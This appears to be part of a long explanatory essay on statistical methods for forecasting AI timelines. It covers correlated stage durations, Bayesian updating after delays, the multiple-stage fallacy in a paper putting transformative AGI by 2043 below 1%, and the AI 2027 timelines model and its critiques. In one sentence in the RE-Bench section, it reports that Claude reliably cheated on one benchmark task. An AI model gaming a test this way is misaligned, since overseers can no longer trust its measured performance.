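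Suppose the first stage takes t years. Before seeing this, the forecaster's probability density for λ was proportional to λ² e^(−4λ). The probability density of a duration t, given λ, is λ e^(−λt). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

λ² e^(−4λ) × λ e^(−λt) = λ³ e^(−(4 + t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a shape of 4 and a rate parameter of 4 + t. The expected duration of the next stage is therefore

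(4 + t)/3 years

If the first stage takes 5 years, the expected length of the next rises from 2 years to 3. If the first takes only 1 year, it falls to about 1.7. If the stages were independent, it would stay at 2 in both cases. The correlation between any two stages is one third, and each extra year in the first stage adds a third of a year to the expected length of the next.

After n completed stages that took T years in total, the expected length of the next stage is (4 + T)/(2 + n) years. This is an average in which the original estimate counts as two earlier stages of two years each. A more confident forecaster would give her original estimate more weight. For example, with a shape parameter of 30 and a rate parameter of 58, the mean is still 2 years, but a five-year first stage raises the next estimate only to 2.1 years.

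The formula also covers a stage that has not finished. If five years have passed and the first stage is still under way, n is 0 and T is 5, so the forecaster expects it to last another 4.5 years and each later stage to take 4.5 years as well. If the first stage then finishes the next day, her estimate for each later stage falls to about 3 years, so reaching the milestone moves her forecast earlier even though the milestone came three years late.

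An unknown rate makes the total much less certain. If the forecaster knew that each stage had a mean of two years, the 80% interval for the total of five exponential stages would be 4.9 to 16.0 years. With the gamma distribution for λ, the interval is 2.7 to 19.6 years. The mean is ten years in both cases, but the median falls from 9.3 years to 7.0.

Very long delays also become far more likely. The chance that a single stage takes more than 20 years is about 0.5%, roughly a hundred times what it would be if the rate were known. Delays can be even more extreme in a model by Li and colleagues, where an exponent determines how strongly better AI speeds up research. An explosion is certain if the exponent is above zero, but the wait can be enormous if it is only just above zero. If a forecaster cannot rule out such values, the chance of waiting longer than t eventually falls only in proportion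 to 1/t, so the expected wait is infinite. The median wait is still finite, which makes it a more useful summary. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations, not empirical forecasts of AI.

### Revising a forecast after a miss

When a milestone arrives late, the forecaster has to decide how much to lengthen her estimates for the later stages. Suppose she expected five stages of two years each, and the first takes five years. Her new expected date for the last milestone depends on how she interprets the three-year delay.

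| Interpretation | Expected length of each remaining stage | Expected end of stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The cause affected only the first stage | 2 years | Year 13 |
| The miss is partial evidence about a shared rate | 3 years | Year 17 |
| The whole path will continue at the observed pace | 5 years | Year 25 |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* considers the last possibility. It estimates that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, while most qualitative predictions were on pace. In the scenario, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. If the slowdown lasted only one year, it would delay all the later dates by about four months.

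Carrying the full 65% forward is reasonable as a conditional forecast, but a forecaster who started with any confidence in the original pace should usually move only part of the way toward 65%. Having many measures does not necessarily make the evidence much stronger, because they may not be independent. One slow year of AI progress can lower scores on twenty benchmarks at once. The result also depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project found a mean pace of 75% when it averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, though it considers this a worse indicator.

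How much a delay in the measured stage should shift later dates also depends on whether the later stages share its rate of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole should not update much from having overestimated progress in 2025. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did tend to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still give a late date for human-level AI, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about the remaining work. One year of slow benchmark results should hardly change that person's later dates.

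Knowing why a stage finished late can greatly change a forecaster's estimate for the next one. In the earlier model with a 20% chance of a slowdown, now with normally distributed durations, a first stage that takes four years raises the probability of a slowdown from 20% to 48% if the forecaster cannot observe whether one occurred. The expected length of the next stage is then about 3 years. If she knows there was no slowdown, the expected length is 2 years, and if she knows there was one, it is 4. A correlation coefficient alone gives the same estimate in all three cases.

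An observer can rarely tell from a few milestones whether the underlying pace is changing. Li and colleagues calculate how many successive improvements the observer must see to distinguish a steady rate of arrival from an accelerating one. If each improvement raises capability by 10% and feedback has the strength they chose for illustration, their approximation gives about 29 improvements for a 5% error rate. Even this figure assumes that the observer knows the starting rate and exactly how large the acceleration would be.

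### Breakthroughs with a shared difficulty

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, uses a similar model to study how expectations about AI could affect interest rates. In this model, transformative AI automates all human labour and greatly speeds up economic growth. It arrives after n technical breakthroughs, where n is uncertain but lies between a minimum and a maximum. Each month, one breakthrough occurs with probability p, which is also uncertain and follows a beta distribution. Maresca cuts off the resulting distribution of arrival times at 60 years and assigns the remaining probability to transformative AI never arriving.

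Maresca says that the breakthroughs have "heterogeneous difficulty", which suggests that each has its own probability of success. But the distribution he names, the beta-negative-binomial, has a single p for all of them. SciPy's *Beta-Negative Binomial Distribution*, the documentation of a widely used statistics library, gives the probability of k failed trials before the nth success as

C(n + k − 1, k) × B(a + n, b + k) / B(a, b)

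Here C is the number of possible orders of the successes and failures before the last success, B is the beta function, and a and b are the parameters of the beta distribution. The formula comes from averaging pⁿ(1 − p)ᵏ over the possible values of p. The same p applies to all n successes, so if the first breakthrough is hard to find, the others probably will be too. If each breakthrough had its own p, the total would follow a different distribution.

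Sharing one p across breakthroughs can make the total time much more uncertain. For example, if a is 3 and b is 46, the expected wait is 24 months per breakthrough. The expected total for five breakthroughs is ten years whether they share one p or each has its own, but the standard deviation is 11.6 years with a shared p and 7.6 years with separate ones. With a shared p, a first breakthrough that takes 60 months raises the expected wait for the second from 24 to 36 months. These figures match those in the gamma example because the beta-negative-binomial is a monthly counterpart of that model.

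Uncertainty about the number of stages, n, widens the forecast further, even when their durations are uncorrelated. Suppose each stage has an independent duration with a mean of two years and a standard deviation of one, and n is equally likely to be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The total then has a standard deviation of 3.6 years, compared with 2.24 years for exactly five stages.

Households in the model make only partial use of the shared p, because each year they learn only whether transformative AI has arrived. Maresca leaves updating on the number of breakthroughs as a possible extension. In the gamma example with five breakthroughs needed, the expected remaining time is 12 years if the first comes at the end of year 5, but 3.6 years if the third comes then. Maresca's households would make the same forecast in both cases.

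Maresca chose the paper's parameters to match forecasts from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Those forecasts give probabilities only for the final date. A model that gives each breakthrough a separate difficulty might fit them about as well, so the paper's numbers are not evidence that real breakthroughs share a difficulty.

### When one delay shortens another stage

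Delays are negatively correlated when trouble in one stage frees resources for another. Suppose a company has ten researchers working on a training method and ten on a system for testing it. Each project needs 20 researcher-years, so both should finish in two years. Then a missing component blocks the testing system for the first 18 months. If nobody moves, the testing system takes three and a half years. If its researchers join the other team, the training method takes one year instead of two. Once the component arrives, all 20 researchers can complete the testing system in another year, two and a half years after the start.

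If each project is equally likely to be the blocked one, then whenever one takes longer, the other takes less time. Moving researchers between projects is harder in practice than in this example, because researchers have different skills and a larger team needs more coordination.

Sharing a pool of researchers can also make two projects' delays positively correlated. If the pool is smaller than expected, both projects slow down, but if it is divided differently than expected, one slows down and the other speeds up. The two effects roughly cancel when the size of the pool is uncertain by about 20% and each project's share by about ten percentage points around one half. The same applies to compute.

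Limited resources can make early progress on one task a sign that the whole project will finish later. MPUG, a group for users of Microsoft's project-planning software, describes a simulated schedule in which the project tended to finish later when certain tasks took place earlier. Those tasks probably occupied people who were needed for more urgent work.

Schuyler observes that most conscientious people work harder when they are behind schedule, though some give up if they fall too far behind. Teams that are ahead may relax or add unnecessary features. Working harder when behind and relaxing when ahead both create a negative correlation between the lengths of consecutive stages. If that correlation were −0.2 across the five stages, and other pairs of stages were uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total would fall from 2.24 to 1.84 years.

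GAO considers negative correlation less common than positive correlation in the programmes it covers. Moving effort away from delayed work helps only if the cause of the delay leaves people something else to work on. A missing component for one project leaves them other work, but a chip shortage that slows every project at a company may not.

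## Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of required steps

Some forecasters estimate the probability that a milestone will arrive by a deadline instead of how long it will take. They list the steps that must happen first, give each one a probability and multiply the probabilities. Dependence between steps can change the result by a factor of ten or more, whereas in forecasts that add durations it mainly changes the width of the range.

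*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a detailed forecast of this kind, with ten steps. The authors count artificial general intelligence (AGI) as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

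| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
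| Human regulation does not derail the project | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The exact product is 0.3996%, so the paper's arithmetic is right. The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.06%, and the probabilities of avoiding the five derailments multiply to 38%. Even a reader who dismissed every risk of derailment, including war, regulation, pandemic and depression, would get only 1.06%.

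Ten probabilities that multiply to 0.4% have a geometric mean of 58%, and raising that mean to 79% would raise the product to 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework with ten factors is almost certain to give low odds, so they ask whether theirs is fair. Their estimate also depends on the deadline, rising from 0.4% for 2043 to 41% for 2100.

### The chain rule

Multiplication does not require the steps to be independent. The chain rule of probability holds for any events, however closely linked:

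P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Reordering the steps changes what each factor means but not the product.

For example, suppose there is a 30% chance of a war that stops the growth of chip production, and a 46% chance that production grows enough if there is no war. The chance of enough chips is then 0.7 × 46%, or 32%. If a forecaster enters 32% for chips and then multiplies by 70% for avoiding war, she gets 23% and has counted the war twice. If there are enough chips, this war did not happen, so the factor for avoiding war should be 100%. She could instead enter 70% for avoiding war first, and then 46% for chips.

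Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they estimated every step conditionally. In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, which raises the probability of those steps. They also expect such a world to have more war, more disruptive regulation and more engineered pandemics, which lowers the probability of other steps.

### How much dependence can change the product

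If five required steps each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. This is the maximum, because all five steps cannot be more likely to succeed than any one of them.

A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives exactly 1/6, or 16.7%. To see why, give each step a normal number made from a common draw G and a separate draw eᵢ, and let the step succeed if the number is positive:

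(G + eᵢ)/√2 > 0, which means G > −eᵢ

All five steps succeed when G is larger than each of the five values −eᵢ. G and these five values are independent draws from the same bell curve, so each of the six is equally likely to be the largest. The probability that all five steps succeed is therefore 1/6.

The conditional probabilities in this example are 50%, 67%, 75%, 80% and 83%. They rise because each success makes it more likely that the common draw was high. A forecaster who used 50% for every step would underestimate the probability that all five succeed by a factor of more than five. With ten such steps the factor is about 93, since the correct probability is 1/11 and assuming independence gives about 0.1%.

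### Whether the paper's conditionals rise enough

The paper's probabilities fall from 60% to 16% over the first three steps. The drop could be reasonable, because low running costs may be much harder to achieve than good algorithms. The relevant comparison is between each step's conditional probability and the probability the authors would have given it without assuming that any other step had succeeded.

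The comparison is possible for chips and power because the paper splits that step in two. It gives 51% for enough silicon wafers, 57% for enough electricity and 46% for both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be only 29%, so the estimate for this pair clearly allows for shared causes. The paper's figures imply a 90% chance of enough electricity if there are enough wafers, which corresponds to a copula correlation of about 0.9.

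Running costs are harder to judge. If the first three steps had a copula correlation of 0.5, a probability of 16% for running costs, conditional on success in the first two steps, would correspond to an unconditional probability of about 7%. This is consistent with the authors' statement that their unconditional probability for very cheap chips is "substantially lower". But a forecaster who started at 16% and did not change it after assuming success in the first two steps would be treating the steps as independent.

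If all ten of the paper's figures were unconditional and every pair of steps had a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all ten steps succeed would be about 8% instead of 0.4%. The 8% is not a corrected forecast, because the authors present their figures as already conditional and expect some risks to grow as AI advances. But the difference shows that a reader cannot evaluate the 0.4% without knowing how thoroughly the authors imagined the earlier steps succeeding when they estimated each later one.

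### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this kind of mistake in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to pass, so the forecast corresponds to an average of about 52% per stage.

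One upset does not refute a 2% forecast, since events with that probability sometimes happen. Yudkowsky objects instead to Silver's method. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him suggesting that Silver judged the later stages with his original picture of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe about Trump and the world after seeing Trump succeed in the earlier ones.

Another cause is reluctance to write down high probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the online reference project Arbital, uses the example of late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 75%. This implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Both figures might have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them. Someone who refuses to assign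 probabilities that high can push the probability of almost anything towards zero by adding stages.

Small errors of this kind compound quickly. If ten steps each have a true conditional probability of 80%, all ten succeed 10.7% of the time. A forecaster who cautiously puts each step at 70% gets 2.8%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers, even when those probabilities are conditional. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

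That bias would not lower every estimate in the AGI paper. A forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities understates a true 90% but overstates a true 5%. The paper's 16% for running costs lowers the total more than any other step, and the bias would make that estimate too high. The objection applies better to the 60% and 70% steps. Even there, it is a reason to check the estimates but does not prove them wrong, since the chain rule holds for any number of steps.

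### Criticisms of the technical steps

The authors also posted their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. A long comment there questioned the first three steps, and Sanders replied in detail.

The commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms means, given that later steps also cover whether the algorithms work in a realistic amount of time. Sanders answered that it is the chance of having, by 2043, algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. He considered higher estimates completely reasonable. This definition risks counting the same obstacle twice, because algorithms that meet it should be more likely to learn fast and have low running costs. How much more likely depends on whether a "realistic" amount of compute could still cost far more than $25 an hour.

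The dispute over learning speed is about feedback from the physical world. The commenter argued that people learn most physical skills within ten years and that a company can train tens of thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel, so even a modest benefit from the copies would shorten training enough. Sanders agreed with nearly all of this but expected real-world interaction to be the bottleneck. A computer can simulate the board game Go perfectly and score it at almost no cost, so AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, could train very quickly. Developers of self-driving cars have imperfect simulations and need expensive fleets and human supervisors. Sanders said he was open to a higher probability.

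He also said that the 40% depends on when the algorithms arrive. If they came in 2038, developers would have only a few years to train them on nearly every human task, whereas if they existed today, learning speed would not be an obstacle. The 40% is therefore an average over early and late arrivals. A list of steps with one deadline leaves out this link between dates, but a simulation of durations would include it automatically.

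The commenter's strongest doubts were about running costs. As the commenter read it, the paper assumes that matching one firing of a synapse, a connection between brain cells, takes between one and ten million arithmetic operations. The commenter objected that AI systems already match people on many visual tasks with far less computation than this implies, and that under this assumption GPT-3 should have performed like a brain of about a thousand neurons. Sanders rejected that implication and denied that the argument requires simulating neurons precisely. The commenter also withdrew part of the criticism after finding that the paper does consider algorithms much more efficient than the brain, giving a 20% chance to a thousandfold improvement over biology.

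The commenter thought 50% was a more appropriate probability that human-level computation requires such precise simulation. If the paper's 16% estimate for low running costs applies when that precision is needed, and low costs are certain when it isn't, the probability for the running-cost step rises to 58% and the whole forecast to 1.4%. This one change contradicts the title's claim of less than 1%, but not the paper's view that transformative AGI by 2043 is very unlikely.

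### Alternative routes

A list of required steps is complete only if AGI cannot arrive any other way. The full probability is the chance that every listed step succeeds plus the chance that AGI arrives even though at least one of them fails. If the first chance is 0.4% and a forecaster gives even a 3% chance to AGI arriving by a route the list omits, the total is 3.4%, most of it from the omitted route.

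Steps can also compensate for one another. The commenter compared the paper's method to calculating the probability that the sum of five normal variables is above its mean as 1/2⁵, as if each variable had to be above its own mean. The correct probability is 1/2, because a high value of one variable can make up for a low value of another. In AI, an unusually efficient algorithm can make up for expensive chips. Sanders replied that the authors avoid this mistake because they multiply conditional probabilities.

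That reply deals with dependence but not fully with compensation. The paper combines software and hardware in a single cost step, so good algorithms can offset poor chips within that step. But efficient algorithms also reduce the number of chips and power plants the world needs. If running costs fell far below $25 an hour, AGI might become transformative without the massive growth in production that the paper requires. The authors defend their steps as generic enough to fit many kinds of algorithm. They acknowledge one specific assumption, that AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor chips from capital-intensive factories.

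The commenter's main alternative was for AI to automate research first, which could then solve the remaining problems in robotics and chip design. In another exchange under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an author answered that training an early AGI might take 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations. The forecast cannot assume that this AGI helps to build the factories and power plants needed to train it. The authors allow for help from its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or an expensive human-level system, but do not expect these to greatly speed up construction. This reasoning is sound for any resource that AGI needs before it can exist, but weaker for robots, which an expensive AGI could help to design.

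*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* considers forecasts that combine several ways for an event to happen, which can produce the opposite error and make the event seem too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance for each were 5%, the total would be 40%. If all ten routes depend on the same breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds may be little higher than the chance for a single route.

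### Which steps have changed since 2023

The clearest change is in algorithms. METR's 50% time horizon has risen from minutes to many hours since 2023. Its tests cover software rather than nearly every human task, so the results support raising the 60% estimate but don't settle it.

Running costs have probably changed more, because the evidence is directly relevant to the comparison with brains. A common rough figure is that a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each firing about once a second. At one to ten million operations per firing, matching a brain would take 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, or at least 100,000 advanced AI chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. No company could dedicate that many chips to each user of a coding assistant. If an agent that completes hours of skilled programming uses fewer than 100 chips at a time, it needs at least a thousand times less computation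 than the brain estimate suggests.

The price per hour can also be low. If a model produces 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and its developer charges $25 per million tokens, an hour of output costs $4.50. If only 35% of attempts succeed, each successful hour costs about $13, before adding the cost of input text and of people to check the work. But the paper's threshold applies to AI that can do almost any job, so a cheap system that still fails at many jobs does not meet it.

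Progress in learning has been less even. Models have improved rapidly on tasks that a computer can score, but less clearly on work that requires judgement, such as METR's exercise in designing evaluations. This fits Sanders's view that learning is slower when feedback is hard to get. All of this evidence comes from software and has little bearing on robots.

Regulation and supply shortages delayed some AI work in 2025 and 2026, but a delay is a derailment in the paper's sense only if it lasts beyond 2043. A delay of a few months matters mainly as evidence of how governments and companies might react to more capable systems.

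| Change to the paper's figures | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| Algorithms at 90% | 0.60% |
| Running costs at 50% | 1.2% |
| Both | 1.9% |
| Algorithms, fast learning and low running costs all certain | 10% |
| The same, with no risk of derailment | 28% |

The new values of 90% and 50% are only illustrative. The last two rows keep the paper's figures for robots, chips and power, which are conditional only on the earlier steps succeeding at some point before 2043. If those steps succeeded by 2030, companies would have 13 years to build robots, factories and power plants, so these probabilities should rise too.

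## The AI 2027 forecast, which adds correlated stage durations

Forecasters who add up durations don't need a deadline, but they must decide how strongly the durations are correlated. The well-known *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) makes this choice explicit. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own coding in 2027. To support that date, the forecast, published in April 2025, presents two simulations, with separate estimates from the forecasting company FutureSearch.

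Both simulations estimate when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. The company could then use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman coder must be able to implement experiments but need not be able to choose them.

The simpler simulation, called time-horizon extension, extrapolates METR's time horizon to the level a superhuman coder would need. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from a benchmark and adds seven stages, called gaps, for the abilities the benchmark leaves out. Eli Lifland gives this second model significantly more weight.

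### Saturating RE-Bench

The first stage ends when AI saturates RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks such as writing scripts to train a model or making its code run faster. The median human expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic count RE-Bench as saturated when an AI averages 1.5 and costs no more than a human. They think the best human could score roughly that in eight hours. They use five of the seven tasks, leaving out one where a model could easily succeed by luck and one where Claude reliably cheated.

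AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, with a ceiling of about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. But the simulation draws the saturation date from each forecaster's own judgement. Lifland and FutureSearch chose an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Nikola Jurkovic chose one from August 2025 to November 2026.

### The seven gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic define the gaps so that each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so AI must cross the gaps in order and their sizes can be added. The table gives the sizes in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace.

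| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland's median | Lifland's 80% interval | FutureSearch's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete clearly specified software projects that take people about a month | 18 | 2 to 144 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 0.5 to 18 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description without ready-made tests | 6 | 0.8 to 45 | 18.3 |
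| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Reach the required number of agents and their speed | 6.9 | 1 to 48 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Overcome any obstacle missing from the list | 5.5 | 1 to 30 | 14.7 |

A separate small simulation estimates the time-horizon gap. At Lifland's median inputs, AI has an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours when it saturates RE-Bench and needs one of about 89 hours. Closing the gap takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months each, close to the simulated median of 18 months. The gap's interval is very wide mainly because the doubling time has an 80% interval from half a month to 18 months.

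The other estimates depend more on intuition. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that removing intermediate feedback from RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work gives even less feedback, and then by 10% to 50%, because AI would already have made most of the necessary progress while crossing earlier gaps. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini model to combine the three ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months. If the ranges are lognormal, their product has an 80% interval of about 0.7 to 27 months when they are independent and 0.2 to 90 months when they are perfectly correlated. The assumed correlation therefore affects the width of the estimate for this one gap, before the simulation adds any gaps together.

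FutureSearch expected every gap except time horizon to take longer to close. Its forecasters doubted that four months of progress would be enough for AI to handle ten times as many lines of code, and they thought companies might struggle to generate training data for projects that complex. On the feedback gap, they pointed out that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores about ten times as often as human experts did, so agents may depend more on a score that real projects lack.

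### A correlation of 0.7

Lifland and Jurkovic draw the gaps using a Gaussian copula, the method described earlier that keeps each gap's distribution but links their percentiles. They use a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that the difficulties of achieving the different capabilities are likely to be correlated. That is plausible, because better planning, for example, would help AI with both long projects and vague instructions. But this argument only supports a positive correlation, and they give no evidence for 0.7 in particular.

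If the gaps are perfectly correlated, they all fall at the same percentile. Each percentile of the total is then the sum of the gaps' values at that percentile, so this limiting case needs no simulation. Lifland's figures add up to 6.3 months at the 10th percentile, 42.5 at the median and 295 at the 90th.

Independence would raise the low end. The total can be 6.3 months or less only if all seven gaps are that short. Independent gaps would have about a 2% chance of this, and an even smaller chance of a total that short, compared with 10% under perfect correlation. Independence would also raise the median. There is about a 49% chance that at least one gap alone takes longer than 42.5 months, and in many other cases several shorter gaps add up to more than that.

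The first two rows below are approximate calculations that treat all seven gaps as lognormal, with Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles. The time-horizon gap is not exactly lognormal in the model.

| Correlation between gaps | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 months | 80 months | 260 months |
| 0.7 | 9 months | 50 months | 300 months |
| 1 | 6.3 months | 42.5 months | 295 months |

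Correlation has its largest proportional effect at the early end, where a correlation of 0.7 cuts the 10th percentile by more than two thirds. The late end changes much less because the gaps are so skewed that a single one can make the total very long. The time-horizon gap, for example, has a 90th percentile of 144 months.

Anyone can test these figures with uvafan's public code, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, which includes an editable input file and a separate version for the May 2025 revision. There appear to be no published runs at other correlations.

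### Converting progress into calendar time

A month of progress at the 2024 pace takes less than a calendar month if AI is speeding up research. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more compute. If algorithms improve V times as fast as in 2024 and compute grows at its old rate, the overall pace is

(V + 1)/2

V rises as AI crosses the gaps. Lifland's median estimate is that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. Suppose V starts at 1.1, and let u be the fraction of the total gap that AI has crossed. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to use the first formula below, but because of a bug their code used the second:

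V = 1 + 0.1 × 75ᵘ

V = 1.1 × 7.73ᵘ

V rises from 1.1 to 8.5 with both formulas, but halfway through it is 1.87 with the intended formula and 3.06 with the one in the code, so the code includes too much help from AI in the middle of the path. Over the whole path, a month of 2024 progress takes an average of 0.65 calendar months with the intended formula and 0.52 with the one in the code.

A rough calculation with the code's formula comes close to the published result. A lognormal delay with Lifland's interval for RE-Bench, counted from April 2025, gives a median of around October 2026. With a correlation of 0.7, the gaps require another 50 months of progress at the 2024 rate, which takes 26 calendar months. Subtracting a month, because companies' internal models are about that far ahead of their public ones, gives November 2028. Lifland reported a median of December 2028 in April 2025. The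 match is partly luck, because the calculation adds medians and leaves out several details of the simulation.

With independent gaps, the same calculation gives about March 2030. The choice of 0.7 over independence therefore made the median roughly 16 months earlier.

### Delays in the model and delays it excludes

The original model includes two slowdowns that affect all remaining gaps at once. Lifland and Jurkovic halve the growth of compute from 2029, because companies may find it hard to keep raising their spending on training. If there is no superhuman coder by about 2028, they also halve the pace of human-driven research, because the number of researchers would grow more slowly.

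The research slowdown has less effect when AI is doing much of the work. If the combined pace of humans and AI is 1.1 times the 2024 rate, the slowdown reduces it to 0.57 times that rate. If the combined pace is 4 times the 2024 rate, it falls only to 2.65. These figures average two cases, one in which AI multiplies what humans achieve and one in which it adds a separate contribution.

Both slowdowns begin at fixed times in every simulated future. They don't affect a future in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, but one that takes until 2035 spends years at the slower pace. The slowdowns therefore make the late arrival dates later without changing the early ones. They would also correlate the calendar durations of the gaps even if the gap sizes were independent, because a long first gap pushes the later ones into the slower years.

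The model leaves out uncertainty about whether and when a delay will occur. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant supply chain disruption. Most of these are common shocks, but the correlation of 0.7 represents only shared technical difficulty, so it is not an estimate of how strongly real delays would be correlated.

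### From model results to final forecasts

Each forecaster also gave an all-things-considered forecast, which draws on both models and on outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy. These are the medians and 80% intervals from April 2025.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
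| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The final medians are one or two years later than those from benchmarks and gaps. One would expect later medians after adding possible wars, regulations and shortages. But the forecasters published no separate probabilities for these events, so readers cannot tell how much delay each one contributes.

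Jurkovic's final forecast has a 90th percentile of 2040, four years earlier than his benchmarks-and-gaps result. Adding shocks that cause delays should have made it later, so the adjustment must have involved something else as well. He probably gave some weight to the time-horizon model, where his 90th percentile was 2033.

The differences between the forecasters are also larger than the adjustments they made to their models. FutureSearch's final median is five years later than Jurkovic's. Much of this difference comes from the gap estimates, whose medians add up to about 75 months for FutureSearch and 33 for Jurkovic.

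### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised both models in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The median from the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved from December 2028 to March 2030, and the median from the time-horizon-extension model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. He tested each change separately with 5,000 simulations, which leaves an error of a month or two.

| Change | Benchmarks and gaps | Time-horizon extension |
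|---|---|---|
| Model diminishing returns to research effort | 8 months later | 13 months later |
| Let the chance of faster-than-exponential growth rise with the time horizon | 1 month earlier | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about the share of progress due to software | 2 months later | 3 months later |
| Raise that share from 50% to 55% | 3 months earlier | 1 month earlier |
| Update the growth of research labour | 4 months later | no change |
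| Update the growth of compute | 2 months later | no change |
| Add uncertainty about how quickly doubling times shrink | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The largest change is in how the models convert research effort into progress. The revised models combine labour and compute into total research effort, and each doubling of that total produces the same amount of progress. Progress therefore slows if effort stops growing quickly, even when no single event interrupts progress.

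The revision moved the late end of the forecasts much further than the early end. For time-horizon extension, the 10th percentile moved six months, from October 2025 to April 2026, while the 90th percentile moved 13 years, from 2039 to 2052. For benchmarks and gaps, the 10th percentile moved two months, and the new 90th percentile is 2095. None of the seven changes in the revision concerns the correlation between gaps.

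### Criticism of the time-horizon curve

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a critique of both models. He found the error in the speed-up formula, which Lifland and Jurkovic say affected the median by about nine months. He mainly objected to the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth, which Lifland considered 45% likely. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon in the original models takes 10% less time than the one before.

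With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time for all later doublings is a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI research. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one, so it would be the same if AI started with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

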